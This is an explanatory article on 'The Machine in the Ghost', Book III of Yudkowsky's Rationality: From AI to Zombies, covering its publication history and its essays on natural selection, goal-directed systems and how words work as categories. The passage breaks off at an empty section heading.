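# "The Machine in the Ghost", Book III of Yudkowsky's Rationality: From AI to Zombies

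## How the blog essays became Book III

*The Machine in the Ghost* is the third of the six books in *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, an ebook by Eliezer Yudkowsky about how people reason and how they could reason better. Its 50 essays cover natural selection, goals and words. Yudkowsky, an American decision theorist who works on the foundations of artificial intelligence (AI), wrote them as blog posts between 2006 and 2009. An editor put them in their present order some years later.

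Yudkowsky published the posts first on Overcoming Bias, a blog founded by the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, the discussion site that followed it. According to *Rationality: Abridged*, a reader's summary of the collection, he posted daily for two years. About half of the posts belonged to thematic series called "sequences", according to *Original Sequences*, LessWrong's index of the old series. The whole body of writing became known as "the Sequences" after these series.

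The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the ebook in March 2015. MIRI, the nonprofit in Berkeley, California, where Yudkowsky does his AI research, was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, edited the collection and wrote an introduction to each of the six books.

### The 2015 ebook

In his release post, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), Bensinger counted 333 essays in 26 sequences, which he lettered A to Z. He added five older essays from Yudkowsky's personal website, written between 2003 and 2008. The collection has about 1,800 pages and 600,000 words. Its title came from a LessWrong user. In *Announcement* (2015), posted earlier that month, Bensinger explained that he wanted the title to warn off anyone expecting a self-help book or an academic text, and to attract readers with some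 tolerance for "weird intellectual topics".

The same post has a line on each of the six books, which together cover this ground:

- Book I, *Map and Territory* (sequences A to D): belief, evidence and explanation, seen through the theory of probability.
- Book II, *How to Actually Change Your Mind* (E to K): confirmation bias and motivated reasoning, the habits that let people keep the beliefs they started with.
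- Book III, *The Machine in the Ghost* (L to N): optimization processes, cognition and concepts. An optimization process is anything that steers outcomes towards a narrow set of possibilities, such as natural selection or a planning mind.
- Book IV, *Mere Reality* (O to T): science and the physical world.
- Book V, *Mere Goodness* (U to W): human values.
- Book VI, *Becoming Stronger* (X to Z): self-improvement and how groups can reason well.

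The reordering addressed an old complaint that the blog posts linked to one another constantly, forwards as well as backwards, and that newcomers who did not want to read the archive by date had no agreed place to start or route to follow. Some readers of the *Announcement* still preferred date order and asked for an appendix that would preserve it. Bensinger replied that the new order would work better, and said in the release post that he had reviewed the contents so that a reader could go from front to back without jumping around. The reordering also dropped 105 posts from the old sequences and added 58 that had never belonged to a sequence.

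### What Book III contains

LessWrong Wiki's *The Machine in the Ghost* numbers the essays of Book III from 131 to 180. A LessWrong reading group worked through the ebook in late 2015 and gave page ranges for its parts, including those in *Rationality Reading Group: Part M* (2015). The page ranges show that the three subjects take up unequal amounts of space.

| Part | Essays | Number of essays | Pages |
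|---|---|---|---|
| *Minds: An Introduction*, by Bensinger | – | – | 539–545 |
| *The Power of Intelligence* | supplementary | – | 547–550 |
| L. "The Simple Math of Evolution" | 131–142 | 12 | 553–613 |
| M. "Fragile Purposes" | 143–152 | 10 | 617–674 |
| N. "A Human's Guide to Words" | 153–180 | 28 | 677–801 |
| *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem* | supplementary | – | 803–826 |

That makes about 290 pages in all. The essays on words take up 125 of them, slightly more than the essays on evolution and goals combined, so a reader who comes to Book III for evolution or AI will spend much of it reading about definitions and categories. Essays in the book average about five pages.

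Two of the ebook's five supplementary essays open and close Book III. *The third book of rationality* (2018) summarises the argument of the four-page opening essay, *The Power of Intelligence*, which is that the brain is a lump of greyish tissue that does not look powerful, and humans have no claws, venom or armour, yet that tissue put people on the moon and rid the world of smallpox. The closing essay is a tutorial on Bayes's theorem, the rule for calculating how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. According to a note on LessWrong's copy, Yudkowsky now considers the tutorial obsolete and prefers a later guide.

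### From the old sequences to the 2015 order

Two of Book III's three parts existed as sequences before anyone planned an ebook. LessWrong's index lists nine essays under "The Simple Math of Evolution" and 28 under "A Human's Guide to Words". The tutorial on Bayes's theorem was the third item in the first sequence, the original "Map and Territory".

In September 2013 MIRI posted a draft table of contents on LessWrong, in *Help us Optimize the Contents of the Sequences eBook* (2013), and asked readers for corrections. The draft has no Book III. It opens with "Map and Territory" and "Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions", followed by the essays on words, which are marked "No changes". Next comes "How to Actually Change Your Mind", a very large block of several sequences, and then the essays on evolution. These have one addition, "Evolutionary Psychology", which the planners thought would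 fit at the end and which many other posts already cited. "Challenging the Difficult", a sequence about attempting very hard problems, comes after that. In the 2013 draft, then, the essays on words and evolution were separated and in the reverse of their current order, and there was no sequence on goals.

The planners were already considering some of the essays on goals, though. The draft ends with a list of posts that the sequences often linked to but did not contain. "Thou Art Godshatter", on why evolution left humans with so many separate desires, had 14 such links, the third-highest count on the list. "Lost Purposes", on activities that continue after the reason for them is gone, had nine. One commenter on the 2013 draft asked for "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", an essay on how much a person leaves unsaid when asking a powerful machine for something. Another, who had just read most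 of Yudkowsky's posts in three days, recommended including nearly everything on the list. A third suggested scoring any ordering by how many links point forward to essays the reader has not reached yet, and trying to reduce that number.

By March 2015 all three of the essays named above were in Book III. "Thou Art Godshatter" became the last of the essays on evolution, and "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" and "Lost Purposes" went into the new sequence on goals. Compared with the old index, the evolution sequence lost one essay, on the speed limit and complexity bound for evolution. "Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers" moved from fifth place to eighth, just before the essays on evolutionary psychology. Four essays about what selection did to human minds and wants were added at the end. The old sequence was mostly about evolution as a process, but its last third is now about people.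 The 28 essays on words kept the order they had on the blog.

The origin of "Fragile Purposes" is less certain. It is very likely one of the four sequences, out of 26, that Bensinger described in the release post as "almost completely new", but this is an inference from the lists. He marked the four in bold, and the copies in circulation have lost the bold type. None of the ten essays in "Fragile Purposes" appears in LessWrong's index of the old sequences. Elimination also supports the inference. Bensinger listed seven sequences separately (A, C, L, S, V, Y and Z) as old material that he had expanded, cut or rearranged. He had also said in the *Announcement* that two of the new sequences were on ethics, which puts them in Book V, where only "Fake Preferences" and "Quantified Humanism" have no forerunner in the index. Of the remaining sequences, all but "Fragile Purposes" and "Lawful Truth",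 the opening sequence of Book IV, carry over an old title or a recognisable piece of an old sequence.

"New" here means newly grouped. Yudkowsky wrote these posts in the same years as the rest, but nobody had put them in order. With the four additions on evolution, they make 14 essays, so Book III contains almost a quarter of the 58 posts that the ebook took from outside the sequences.

### Bensinger's reasons for the grouping

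Bensinger's *Minds: An Introduction*, which opens the book, gives the fullest explanation of why these three subjects appear together. It starts from the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle attacked the doctrine that minds and bodies are two separate kinds of thing, and mockingly called it "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine".

Bensinger argues that rejecting the doctrine has helped people less than they suppose. Someone can accept that the mind is the working of the brain and still think about beliefs, decisions and desires in terms that have almost nothing in common with the terms for physical things. Unless a better predictive model replaces the old picture, purposes and desires go on behaving "like free-floating ghosts", cut off from the rest of what that person knows. Using scientific-sounding words like "bias" and "rationality" does not prevent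 this by itself. He thinks people are similarly confused about anything that looks purposeful, including evolution and AI.

Bensinger then explains the plan of the book. He suggests that if people cannot easily see what they are by looking inward, they may learn more "by using obviously inhuman processes as a mirror". One such process is natural selection, which produces things that look designed although no one designs them. Another is an AI program, because its builders have to put in every piece of understanding that a human listener would supply without being told.

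The title reverses Ryle's phrase "the ghost in the machine". Bensinger comes close to commenting on the reversal when he writes that the appearance of a ghost in the machine is itself "the hidden work of a machine". On that reading, the machine produces the ghost, and science can study the ghost like any other product. "Ghosts in the Machine", one of the essays on goals, uses the phrase in a similar way. According to the reading group's summary, it argues against the idea that a programmer gives instructions to a mind already inside the computer, when in fact the programmer has to create that mind.

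Bensinger explains the order of the parts by the purpose of each sequence. The essays on evolution are meant to make readers feel how far apart the history that produced them, their present biology, and their actual desires are. The essays on words deal with how thinking relates to forming concepts. "Fragile Purposes" goes between the two, "bridging the gap", because it steps back from both evolution and human thought to minds and goal-directed systems in general. He also intends it to show where Yudkowsky's approach to philosophy comes from. Yudkowsky had written in his first post on Overcoming Bias that he came to understand rationality while wrestling with the problem of building a general artificial intelligence. Bensinger takes this to mean that Yudkowsky finds it about as hard to discuss human rationality without AI as to discuss AI without rationality.

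This account fits the essays on evolution and AI well, but it fits the essays on words much less well. Human categories are not an inhuman process to compare people with, and Bensinger gives only one sentence to the sequence on words, which fills more pages than the other two combined. The short description at the head of *The Machine in the Ghost* on Read the Sequences, a website that carries the full text, leaves out the subject of words entirely. It opens with the question of why humans have not evolved to be more rational and ends with goal-directed systems that "lose their purpose".

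The history of the drafts suggests a more practical explanation, though nobody involved has confirmed it. The evolution and words sequences were finished and popular, but they were left over once the two opening sequences had merged into Book I and "How to Actually Change Your Mind" had become Book II. The bridge between them did not exist in 2013, so somebody assembled it later from loose posts that readers wanted in the book anyway. The drafts don't show whether Bensinger first saw a common theme and then collected posts that expressed it, or first had the posts and then found that they linked the two sequences.

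In the new order, anyone who reads straight through reaches four essays that use probability and information theory before the tutorial on Bayes's theorem, which the old order had placed near the very beginning. These essays, which include "Conditional Independence, and Naive Bayes", come near the end of the sequence on words.

### The 2018 edition and the missing volumes

Bensinger had promised in the *Announcement* that the six books would also appear separately, in print and as audiobooks. The first printed volumes came out almost four years later, in December 2018. MIRI's *Announcing a new edition of "Rationality: From AI to Zombies"* (2018) priced *Map and Territory* at $6.50 and *How to Actually Change Your Mind* at $8, and let buyers choose what to pay for the electronic versions.

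Readers had asked for these books to suit newcomers better, even if that made them less faithful to the blog, and MIRI largely did as they asked. It rewrote and reorganised the opening sequence of Book I and cut all but one essay of the sequence "Against Doublethink" from Book II. It also wrote out the important references that had been hidden behind links and gave each volume a glossary. The other four volumes, including Book III, were to follow "over the coming months".

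No release of the remaining volumes has been announced. In September 2026, almost eight years later, MIRI still promised them in nearly the same words on its page for the series and suggested that readers use the older edition in the meantime. About three years after the release, a LessWrong reader who wanted a matching set asked what had happened to the rest. The reply was that LessWrong's own team had considered producing a complete edition but had many other priorities, so it would happen "maybe sometime in the next year. Or, maybe, never." Another LessWrong user, who had originally asked MIRI for paper books, has offered to donate thousands of dollars if MIRI finishes the series.

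Book III therefore exists only in its 2015 form, without the changes MIRI made for newcomers in 2018. Someone who reads the first two volumes in print has to switch to the older text for the third. The essay numbers 131 to 180 also come from the 2015 ebook. They no longer match a count that starts from the revised volumes, because MIRI added and removed essays there.

MIRI offers the complete 2015 ebook as a download, and Amazon sells it too. The audiobook is on Audible and is also a free podcast, with separate episodes for Bensinger's introduction and each essay of Book III, according to one episode listing. The essays are online at Read the Sequences and in LessWrong's *Rationality: A-Z*. Readers make the paper copies themselves, which the ebook's licence allows, since anyone may copy and adapt it free for non-commercial use. One reader who commented on the release post typeset all six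 books as a single large-format volume of about 650 pages, which a print-on-demand service printed for about $12.

Some catalogues make *The Machine in the Ghost* look like a separate edition. Margins, for example, lists it under its own title with the date 2015. This entry refers to part of the 2015 collection and is not evidence of a separate volume, since its description reads "Book III within" the larger ebook and its date is the ebook's.

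## What the essays on evolution and goals argue

The 12 essays of "The Simple Math of Evolution", sequence L, together argue that natural selection produces things that look designed but has no foresight, and that biologists can calculate how weak and slow it is. They also argue that organisms carry out adaptations, traits that helped their ancestors reproduce, and do not themselves pursue reproduction. In "Fragile Purposes", sequence M, Yudkowsky extends this thinking to anything that steers towards a goal.

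### Selection without foresight

In the opening essay, *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky argues against a vague belief he thinks many people hold, that evolution somehow puts purpose into nature. They know that no designer exists, but they still ask which genes would be "helpful" without asking whom the genes would help. A rattlesnake's rattle warns other animals, but the benefit to those animals cannot be why snakes have rattles, because a gene becomes more common only if its own effects lead to more copies of it in the next generation. The rattle must have benefited the snakes that had it, perhaps by keeping predators away.

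Evolution does not plan ahead. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells sit at the back of the retina, and the nerves leave from the front and pass back through it to the brain, which creates a blind spot. An engineer could turn the retina round by changing several parts at once, but a mutation that turned only the cells would blind the animal, and the gene would disappear however good the finished redesign might have been. Evolution also does not reconcile the interests of different species, so foxes get better at catching rabbits while rabbits get better at escaping. A gene can even spread while pushing its own species towards extinction, because its spread depends only on how it does against rival genes.

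Yudkowsky puts numbers on these limits in *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. His example is a mutation whose carriers have, on average, 1.03 times as many children as everyone else, an advantage (s) of 0.03. Most such mutations die out early, since a new one starts in a single individual who may leave no children for unrelated reasons. The chance that it reaches the whole population, which geneticists call fixation, is roughly:

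Probability of fixation = 2s = 2 × 0.03 = 6%

Population size makes no difference to this figure. It does affect how long a successful mutation takes to spread:

Generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

Here N is the population size and ln is the natural logarithm. For a population of 100,000, the formula gives 2 × 11.513 / 0.03, or about 768 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is about 19,000 years. For 500,000 it gives 875 generations, only 107 more, because logarithms grow slowly. A 3% advantage is large for a mutation. A mutation with a 1% advantage would need 2,763 generations to spread through a population of one million, Yudkowsky's figure for the number of humans in hunter-gatherer times.

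A mutation that dies out can occur again, but usually only after many generations. In a population of a million, with one copying error per hundred million DNA bases in each generation, a particular one-letter change appears about once every hundred generations. If each appearance has a 6% chance of spreading through the population, it would take an average of about 17 appearances, or 1,700 generations, for one to succeed. That is longer than the 921 generations the mutation would then take to spread.

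Traits that need several genes evolve even more slowly. Suppose gene B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that also carry gene A. While 1% of the population has A, the average advantage of B is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. Once every animal has A, the chance is 10%. So B usually spreads only after A has finished spreading, and any gene that depends on B usually spreads only after B has. A programmer, by contrast, can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

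The 2s rule is an approximation. A reader in the LessWrong thread *Seq Rerun Evolutions Are Stupid But Work Anyways* gave a more precise formula, (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns)), which puts the chance at 5.8% instead of 6%. The 2s rule fails for very large advantages (at s = 0.6 it gives a probability of 120%), but this doesn't affect an argument about small ones.

In "No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices", Yudkowsky uses Price's equation to limit where evolutionary theory applies. Under the equation, the average of a trait shifts in each generation by the covariance between that trait and fitness. These shifts add up to substantial change only if the correlation lasts for many generations, with faithful inheritance, new variation and frequent births. Companies do not meet these conditions, so he concludes that they do not evolve in the biological sense, however fiercely they compete.

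### The flour beetles and group selection

*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* gives the main example of experts getting selection wrong. Before 1966, several biologists, including Vero Wynne-Edwards, Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, believed that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Selection among individuals cannot produce such restraint, because individuals that breed freely leave more offspring. These biologists appealed instead to selection among groups. They argued that if a species lives in partly isolated groups, the restrained groups should survive famines and recolonise the territory of groups that have starved.

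Yudkowsky objects that the evolution of such restraint is possible but very difficult. The rabbits a restrained fox leaves uneaten are available to every fox nearby, including the unrestrained ones and their many cubs. Restraint can spread only if C/B < F_ST, where C is the cost to the animal that holds back, B is the benefit to its neighbours, and F_ST is the average relatedness between an animal and the neighbours that benefit. If F_ST is 0.05, the benefit must be more than 20 times the cost.

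He also describes a simulation in which altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3%, but purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as selfish ones. Each group had 25 members, and migrants from other groups replaced 20% of the dead. Altruists and selfish individuals coexisted under these conditions. Doubling either the group size or the fitness loss made selfishness universal, and halving the benefit of altruism made it universal or nearly so. Once altruism reduced fitness by more than 10%, it needed groups of about five.

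In 1976 the biologist Michael Wade reported a laboratory experiment that created the conditions for group selection. He kept flour beetles in separate groups and repeatedly bred the next generation from the groups with the fewest adults. The adults evolved to eat other beetles' eggs and larvae, especially the female larvae. Anyone who shared Wynne-Edwards's hopes would have expected them to lay fewer eggs and live with plenty of food for all.

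Yudkowsky thinks this shows where the earlier biologists went wrong. They started from an attractive picture of nature in balance and then looked for a mechanism that would produce it. When they found one, they did not ask what else it might produce. Cannibalism also keeps numbers down, and it gives the cannibal a meal and leaves its own young with fewer competitors.

Yudkowsky's verdict on restrained breeding is the standard one in biology, even among people who disagree about group selection in general. The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects the newer versions of group selection too, arguing in *The False Allure of Group Selection* (2012) that the idea makes less sense the more carefully one thinks about it. John Tooby, in *On The False Allure of Group Selection*, a comment on Pinker's essay, called clearing away such misconceptions the most important advance in evolutionary biology since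 Darwin. Peter Turchin believes that competition between groups shaped human societies, but he also rejects Wynne-Edwards's version, which he calls "naïve group selectionism".

The disagreement is about what came later and about the beetles themselves. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, a paper on artificial selection, gives the sizes of Wade's groups, which Yudkowsky leaves out. Wade had bred from the largest groups as well as the smallest. After nine rounds of selection, groups in the large-group line averaged 178 beetles and those in the small-group line only 20. Defenders of group selection regard this as a success. ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection* applies the standard of ordinary breeding experiments, in which a shift in the offspring shows that selection on individuals has worked. By that standard, selection on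 Wade's groups worked very well.

Wade himself reads his experiment this way. He is the last author of a 2026 review that, according to ScienceBlog's *Evolution Is Not Just About Survival of the Fittest Individual*, covered nearly 3,000 articles and found 280 studies with solid support for multilevel selection, or selection that acts on individuals and groups at once. ScienceBlog also describes an experiment on hens by the agricultural scientist William Muir. When Muir bred from the most productive hen in each cage, he got aggressive birds that pecked their cage-mates into submission, and total output fell. When he instead bred from the most productive cages, the birds were docile and output per cage rose 160% within five generations.

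In both experiments a person chose which groups would breed. The experiments show that group selection can be powerful, but not how often nature provides similar conditions. Yudkowsky acknowledges some of this, saying that group selection revived "in drastically different form", that neighbourhood structure always creates some group-level pressure, and that enforcement within groups changes the calculation. His formula comes from a 1975 paper by David Sloan Wilson, who later became one of the best-known defenders of group selection. Still, someone who read only this essay would probably take the beetle experiment as evidence against the theory, even though group selection changed the beetles a great deal, in a direction nobody had hoped for.

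The hen experiment also complicates the moral about beauty. Muir's second method produced the kind of cooperation Wynne-Edwards had hoped to find in nature, because Muir selected for eggs per cage and hens that fight lay fewer eggs. Wade got cannibalism because he selected for groups with few adults, and eating the young reduces the number that reach adulthood.

### Organisms that do not pursue reproduction

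In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, Yudkowsky argues that animals do not want descendants above all, even though selection favours whatever leads to more of them. The essay takes its central idea from a 1992 chapter by Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides. His example is the taste for sugar and fat. Calories were scarce for the ancestors of modern humans. According to the magazine Sapiens, sweetness let foragers judge the calories in a plant with a quick taste, before they put much work into gathering it. People who liked sweet things ate better and left more children. Today calories are cheap in rich countries and too many of them do harm, but sugar tastes as good as ever. People therefore eat biscuits when they are not starving, which nobody whose real aim was to spread their genes would do.

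Yudkowsky compares a taste bud to a screwdriver. A screwdriver designed for one kind of screw will not reshape itself to fit another, because its purpose existed only in the designer's mind. He distinguishes a thing's cause, its physical shape, its consequences and what it means to the people who use it. A taste bud's cause is a long history of ancestors who liked sugar and had children. Its shape is a molecular sensor wired to the brain's reward circuits. Its consequence today may be obesity and fewer children, the reverse of the pattern that produced it.

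Describing a chess program as trying to win is useful, even though the program only executes instructions, as long as the description predicts its moves. Describing people as trying to maximise their fitness gives wrong predictions wherever modern life differs from ancestral life, as with sweets and contraception. In the ancestral environment, it gives much the same predictions as describing people as executing adaptations.

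*Thou Art Godshatter*, the last essay of the sequence, uses this to explain why people want so many different things. Yudkowsky grants that selection could in principle have produced a creature whose only goal was to reproduce. Such a creature would eat without a separate desire for food, because it would know that starving animals have no young. It would have sex only to reproduce and would stop eating sweets when they became harmful.

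Evolution did not give humans the single goal of genetic fitness because brains had to guide behaviour for millions of years before any brain could represent such an idea, which biologists worked out only recently. Early brains learned from rewards instead. An animal cannot work out that sugar in autumn means fat in winter and offspring the next summer, but it can learn to go back to food that tastes good. So animals evolved separate rewards for eating, mating, building nests, helping siblings and exploring. When human ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get the rewards they already had, which was a much smaller change than rebuilding the whole system around one goal.

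Yudkowsky calls the result "a thousand shards of desire". Each desire once correlated with reproduction, and people now pursue many of them for their own sake. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates the same idea with an everyday example in which evolution made the author hungry, and the author worked out how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

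This account is persuasive for hunger and lust. It is much looser for music or the love of learning, where an ancestral benefit is easy to imagine but hard to test. The sequence includes one test, an experiment that compared how much grief people expected parents to feel at the death of children of different ages with the reproductive prospects of children of those ages in a hunter-gatherer society. The experiment supports an evolutionary origin for one strong emotion, but it cannot show that every human value began in the same way.

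### From evolution to any goal-directed system

The ten essays of "Fragile Purposes" extend the criticism of wishful biologists' thinking about natural selection to anyone who expects any optimization process to share human preferences. In "Anthropomorphic Optimism", as *Rationality Reading Group* summarises it, Yudkowsky warns against composing clever arguments that evolution will do what one wants, since arguments have no effect on evolution.

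The mathematics is in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*. A terminal value is something wanted for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something wanted only for what it leads to. Yudkowsky thinks people manage this distinction easily when they plan a trip to the shops and muddle it when they talk about goals in the abstract, partly because English uses "want" for both. He therefore describes an ideal decision-maker with a list of actions, a list of outcomes, a utility (a number for how good each outcome is) and a probability for each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all outcomes, of utility times probability:

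EU(action) = Σ U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

His example is a sister with pneumonia. Her survival has a utility of 1 and her death a utility of 0. Penicillin raises her chance of living from 30% to 90%.

| Action | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Give penicillin | (1 × 0.9) + (0 × 0.1) | 0.9 |
| Do not give it | (1 × 0.3) + (0 × 0.7) | 0.3 |

Suppose the decision-maker has chosen to give the penicillin, then learns that the patient is severely allergic and that the drug would cut her chance of living to 10%. The expected utility of giving it falls to 0.1 and the choice reverses, although her life is worth exactly as much as before, because the drug never had any utility of its own. In Yudkowsky's account, instrumental value is a shortcut that saves a planner from recalculating everything. A sensible planner drops the shortcut when the usual connection fails, so someone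 who values an open car door only as a way into the car does not rip the door off with a steam shovel.

Yudkowsky uses the same distinction against the claim that everyone is selfish. A philosopher says that a mother helps her son only for the happiness it brings her. When told of a mother who died pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have valued that choice most. The philosopher has switched from a claim about which outcomes a mother values to one about how she ranks her actions. Any decision-maker picks the action it ranks highest, whatever outcomes it cares about, so the reply is no evidence of selfishness.

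The formula assumes that somebody can write down the utilities, but *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* argues that this is impossible for human purposes. Yudkowsky imagines a person in a wheelchair whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The person owns an "Outcome Pump", a device that resets time until a specified outcome happens. It has no mind and takes no instructions in English, so the owner shows it a photograph of the mother and sets it to favour futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body into the sky.

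The owner could forbid explosions, but the mother might then fall from a window and break her neck. Each added condition rules out one disaster and leaves others possible. People do not notice how much their request leaves out because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. Yudkowsky cites the beetles as another example of this blindness. The owner's wishes include the mother's life, health and peace of mind and, preferably, the survival of the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no safe wish is "smaller than an entire human morality". In a note added in May 2024, he stressed that the essay is about the complexity of human values and does not claim that an AI would fail to understand them.

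Some readers have objected that the Pump need not be so dangerous. In effect, it multiplies the ordinary probability of each future by the chance that the future escapes a reset. If a rescue by firefighters is normally 100,000 times as likely as an explosion that throws her clear, the explosion becomes more likely only when the settings favour it by more than that factor. With a mild preference for distance, the firefighters would usually rescue her. The objection is correct, and it limits the argument to systems that push hard towards an extreme.

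*Artificial Addition* is about the people who build such systems. Yudkowsky imagines a world where humans can add by instinct but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators store long lists of addition facts that experts typed in, and fail on any sum not listed. Some researchers want to add more facts. Others want to copy evolution, scan a brain, wait for faster computers, or build a machine that learns sums by looking at apples or reading the Web. None of them tries to find out what addition is. Yudkowsky concludes that a machine that can only play back facts lacks whatever produced them, and that clever ways to get around one's own ignorance tend to fail.

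The parable is persuasive because the reader already knows that addition has a short, exact rule. The comparison cannot settle whether intelligence has anything similar, which is the question in dispute. *The world where LLMs are possible* (2023), a LessWrong post by an admirer of the essay, says that the essay "aged not so well" in dismissing some of these proposals.

In *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky turns to human institutions. He describes students who work hard at subjects they mean to forget after the exam, because a job requires a degree and the degree requires the course. He also describes a Soviet shoe factory that beat its quota by making lots of tiny shoes. He cites a San Francisco Bay Area survey in which 80% of teachers of the youngest classes spent less than an hour a week on science, and he blames the time that compulsory tests take up. The evidence is mostly anecdotal, and he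 admits he could not find the source for one figure on testing.

Yudkowsky's explanation of how purposes get lost is more useful than his anecdotes. One person going to a shop for chocolate can keep the whole chain of steps in mind, and won't keep opening and closing the car door after learning that the shop has none. But an organisation has to pay people for what it can measure now, so it ends up paying someone to open car doors. The purpose can get lost even when each person in the chain is acting sensibly from their own point of view.

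### How much rests on analogy

Part of this reasoning doesn't depend on the analogy with evolution. Strong selection for a measure produces whatever scores well on it, regardless of what people had in mind when they chose the measure. This holds for beetles, hens and shoe factories, though the beetle example makes it easier to believe.

The claim that a mind will not share the goal of the process that made it is less secure. Humans prove that this can happen, but they are only one example, and the reasons Yudkowsky gives are peculiar to evolution, which works slowly, cannot redesign several parts at once, and had to shape brains that could not represent its selection criterion. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he says that a human engineer would have built the planner around the goal directly and avoided the "failure mode" of contraception. By that account, a designer with foresight need not repeat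 what happened to humans. Yudkowsky refused to apply evolutionary theory to corporations because they lack the conditions it requires, so it is fair to ask whether other processes that make minds share the conditions his explanation relies on.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope rejects a related inference, that because human abilities grew suddenly, AI abilities will jump in a similar way during training. His objection concerns abilities, so it does not directly answer a claim about goals, but both inferences depend on evolution resembling AI training in the respects that mattered.

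"Fragile Purposes" gives a separate reason to expect trouble, which is that designers cannot state everything they want. Designers with complicated wants would have this problem even if evolution had produced animals that cared only about reproduction. Sequence L explains how human wants came to be so numerous, but the argument about wishes depends only on the fact that they are numerous. People can check that against their own preferences without deciding how those preferences evolved.

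## What the essays on words and Bayes's theorem argue

"A Human's Guide to Words", sequence N, turns from what people want to how they categorize things. Yudkowsky's main claim is that applying a word is usually a prediction. Someone who glimpses a shape behind a hedge and thinks "dog" already expects barking and teeth. The essays, which he published in early 2008, explain how these predictions work and how words hide them.

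The early essays argue that a definition can't establish a fact. In the old syllogism, all humans are mortal, Socrates is human, and so Socrates is mortal. But *Rationality Reading Group* explains in its summary that if "mortal" is part of the definition of "human", nobody can call Socrates human until they have seen that he is mortal, and by then the argument tells them nothing new. In practice people call him human because he talks and walks on two legs, and then guess that hemlock would kill him as it kills others. The guess is good, but a quirk of his biochemistry could make it wrong, however "human" is defined.

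### Bleggs and rubes

In *Disguised Queries*, Yudkowsky puts the reader to work in a factory, sorting objects from a conveyor belt into two bins. The supervisor calls the blue eggs "bleggs" and the red cubes "rubes". The two kinds turn out to differ in other ways as well:

| Feature | Typical blegg | Typical rube |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Blue | Red |
| Shape | Egg | Cube |
| Surface | Furred | Smooth |
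| Touch | Flexible | Hard |
| Transparency | Opaque | Slightly translucent |
| In the dark | Glows faintly | Does not glow |
| Inside | Vanadium ore | Palladium |

The worker soon finds a purple egg that is furred, flexible and opaque, and immediately thinks of it as an oddly coloured blegg, although the definition said blue. The supervisor agrees. The factory sorts the objects to get at the metals, which are listed in the last row of the table. Defining "blegg" as "object containing vanadium" also fails, because only about 98% of ordinary-looking bleggs contain vanadium, and the other 2% contain palladium. Vanadium is found in 95% of purple bleggs and 92% of hard ones.

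If a scanner finds palladium in a normal-looking egg, the egg belongs in the rube bin, because the bins are for metals. But eggs with palladium glow in the dark as often as other eggs, so someone about to switch off the lights should expect it to behave like a blegg. Yudkowsky calls "Is it a blegg?" a disguised query because it stands in for another question, and the right answer depends on which one. He gives the real-life example of arguing over whether atheism is a religion. He suspects that people who say it is want to show that atheists reason no better than believers, or that atheism is no less likely to lead to violence, and a dictionary definition of "religion" can't settle either claim.

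### Two networks and a leftover question

Even if the worker had checked every feature in the table and had nothing left to predict, many people would still wonder whether the egg was *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky tries to explain that feeling in *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, using two simple artificial neural networks he had introduced in *Neural Categories*. Each is a set of units that pass signals to one another through connections of different strengths, and each uses the features someone has observed to predict the others.

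In Network 1, every feature connects directly to every other, and no unit represents "blegg". The network learns by strengthening the connections between features that often occur together, so that blue comes to predict fur and fur to predict vanadium. In Network 2, the features connect only to a central unit, which represents the category. The observed features push this unit towards "blegg" or "rube", and the unit then determines the predictions for the unobserved features.

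| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Connections for 5 features | 10 | 5 |
| Connections for 100 features | 4,950 | 100 |
| Speed | Signals circulate until they settle, which may take long or never happen | One pass in and one pass out |
| Weakness | Counts the same evidence twice as signals go back and forth | Misses some patterns within a category |
| When every feature is known | No unit is left undecided | The central unit can still vary |

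If red objects in the factory never glowed, but red furred objects were otherwise like bleggs, Network 2 would miss the pattern. Yudkowsky thinks people would probably miss it too, unless someone showed them all the odd objects at once. He says neither design is biologically realistic, but he guesses the brain is closer to Network 2, because natural selection favours what is fast and uses few resources, and because few animals are halfway between a cat and a dog.

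People whose brains work like Network 2 notice a question about the object that still seems open, but they are not aware of the central unit. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why people still ask whether Pluto is a planet when astronomers know its orbit, shape and mass. He adds that even the sensible reply, "It depends on how you define 'planet'", comes from a Network 2 mind, since it is about how to set up the central unit. A Network 1 mind would have no question left to ask once it knew those facts about Pluto.

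An admirer quoted in *Categorisation and Concepts* credits this essay with solving "something like 25% of extant philosophical problems". That is too much credit for an argument whose evidence is a thought experiment and the reader's sense that a question remains. Yudkowsky also gives two explanations for disputes about words, which call for different responses. People may argue about whether Pluto is a planet because the question still feels unanswered to them, and then they can stop. They may also want something that depends on the answer, in which case they should argue about that instead. Asking what would change if the answer were yes is a fair way to find out which explanation applies.

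### What makes one boundary better than another

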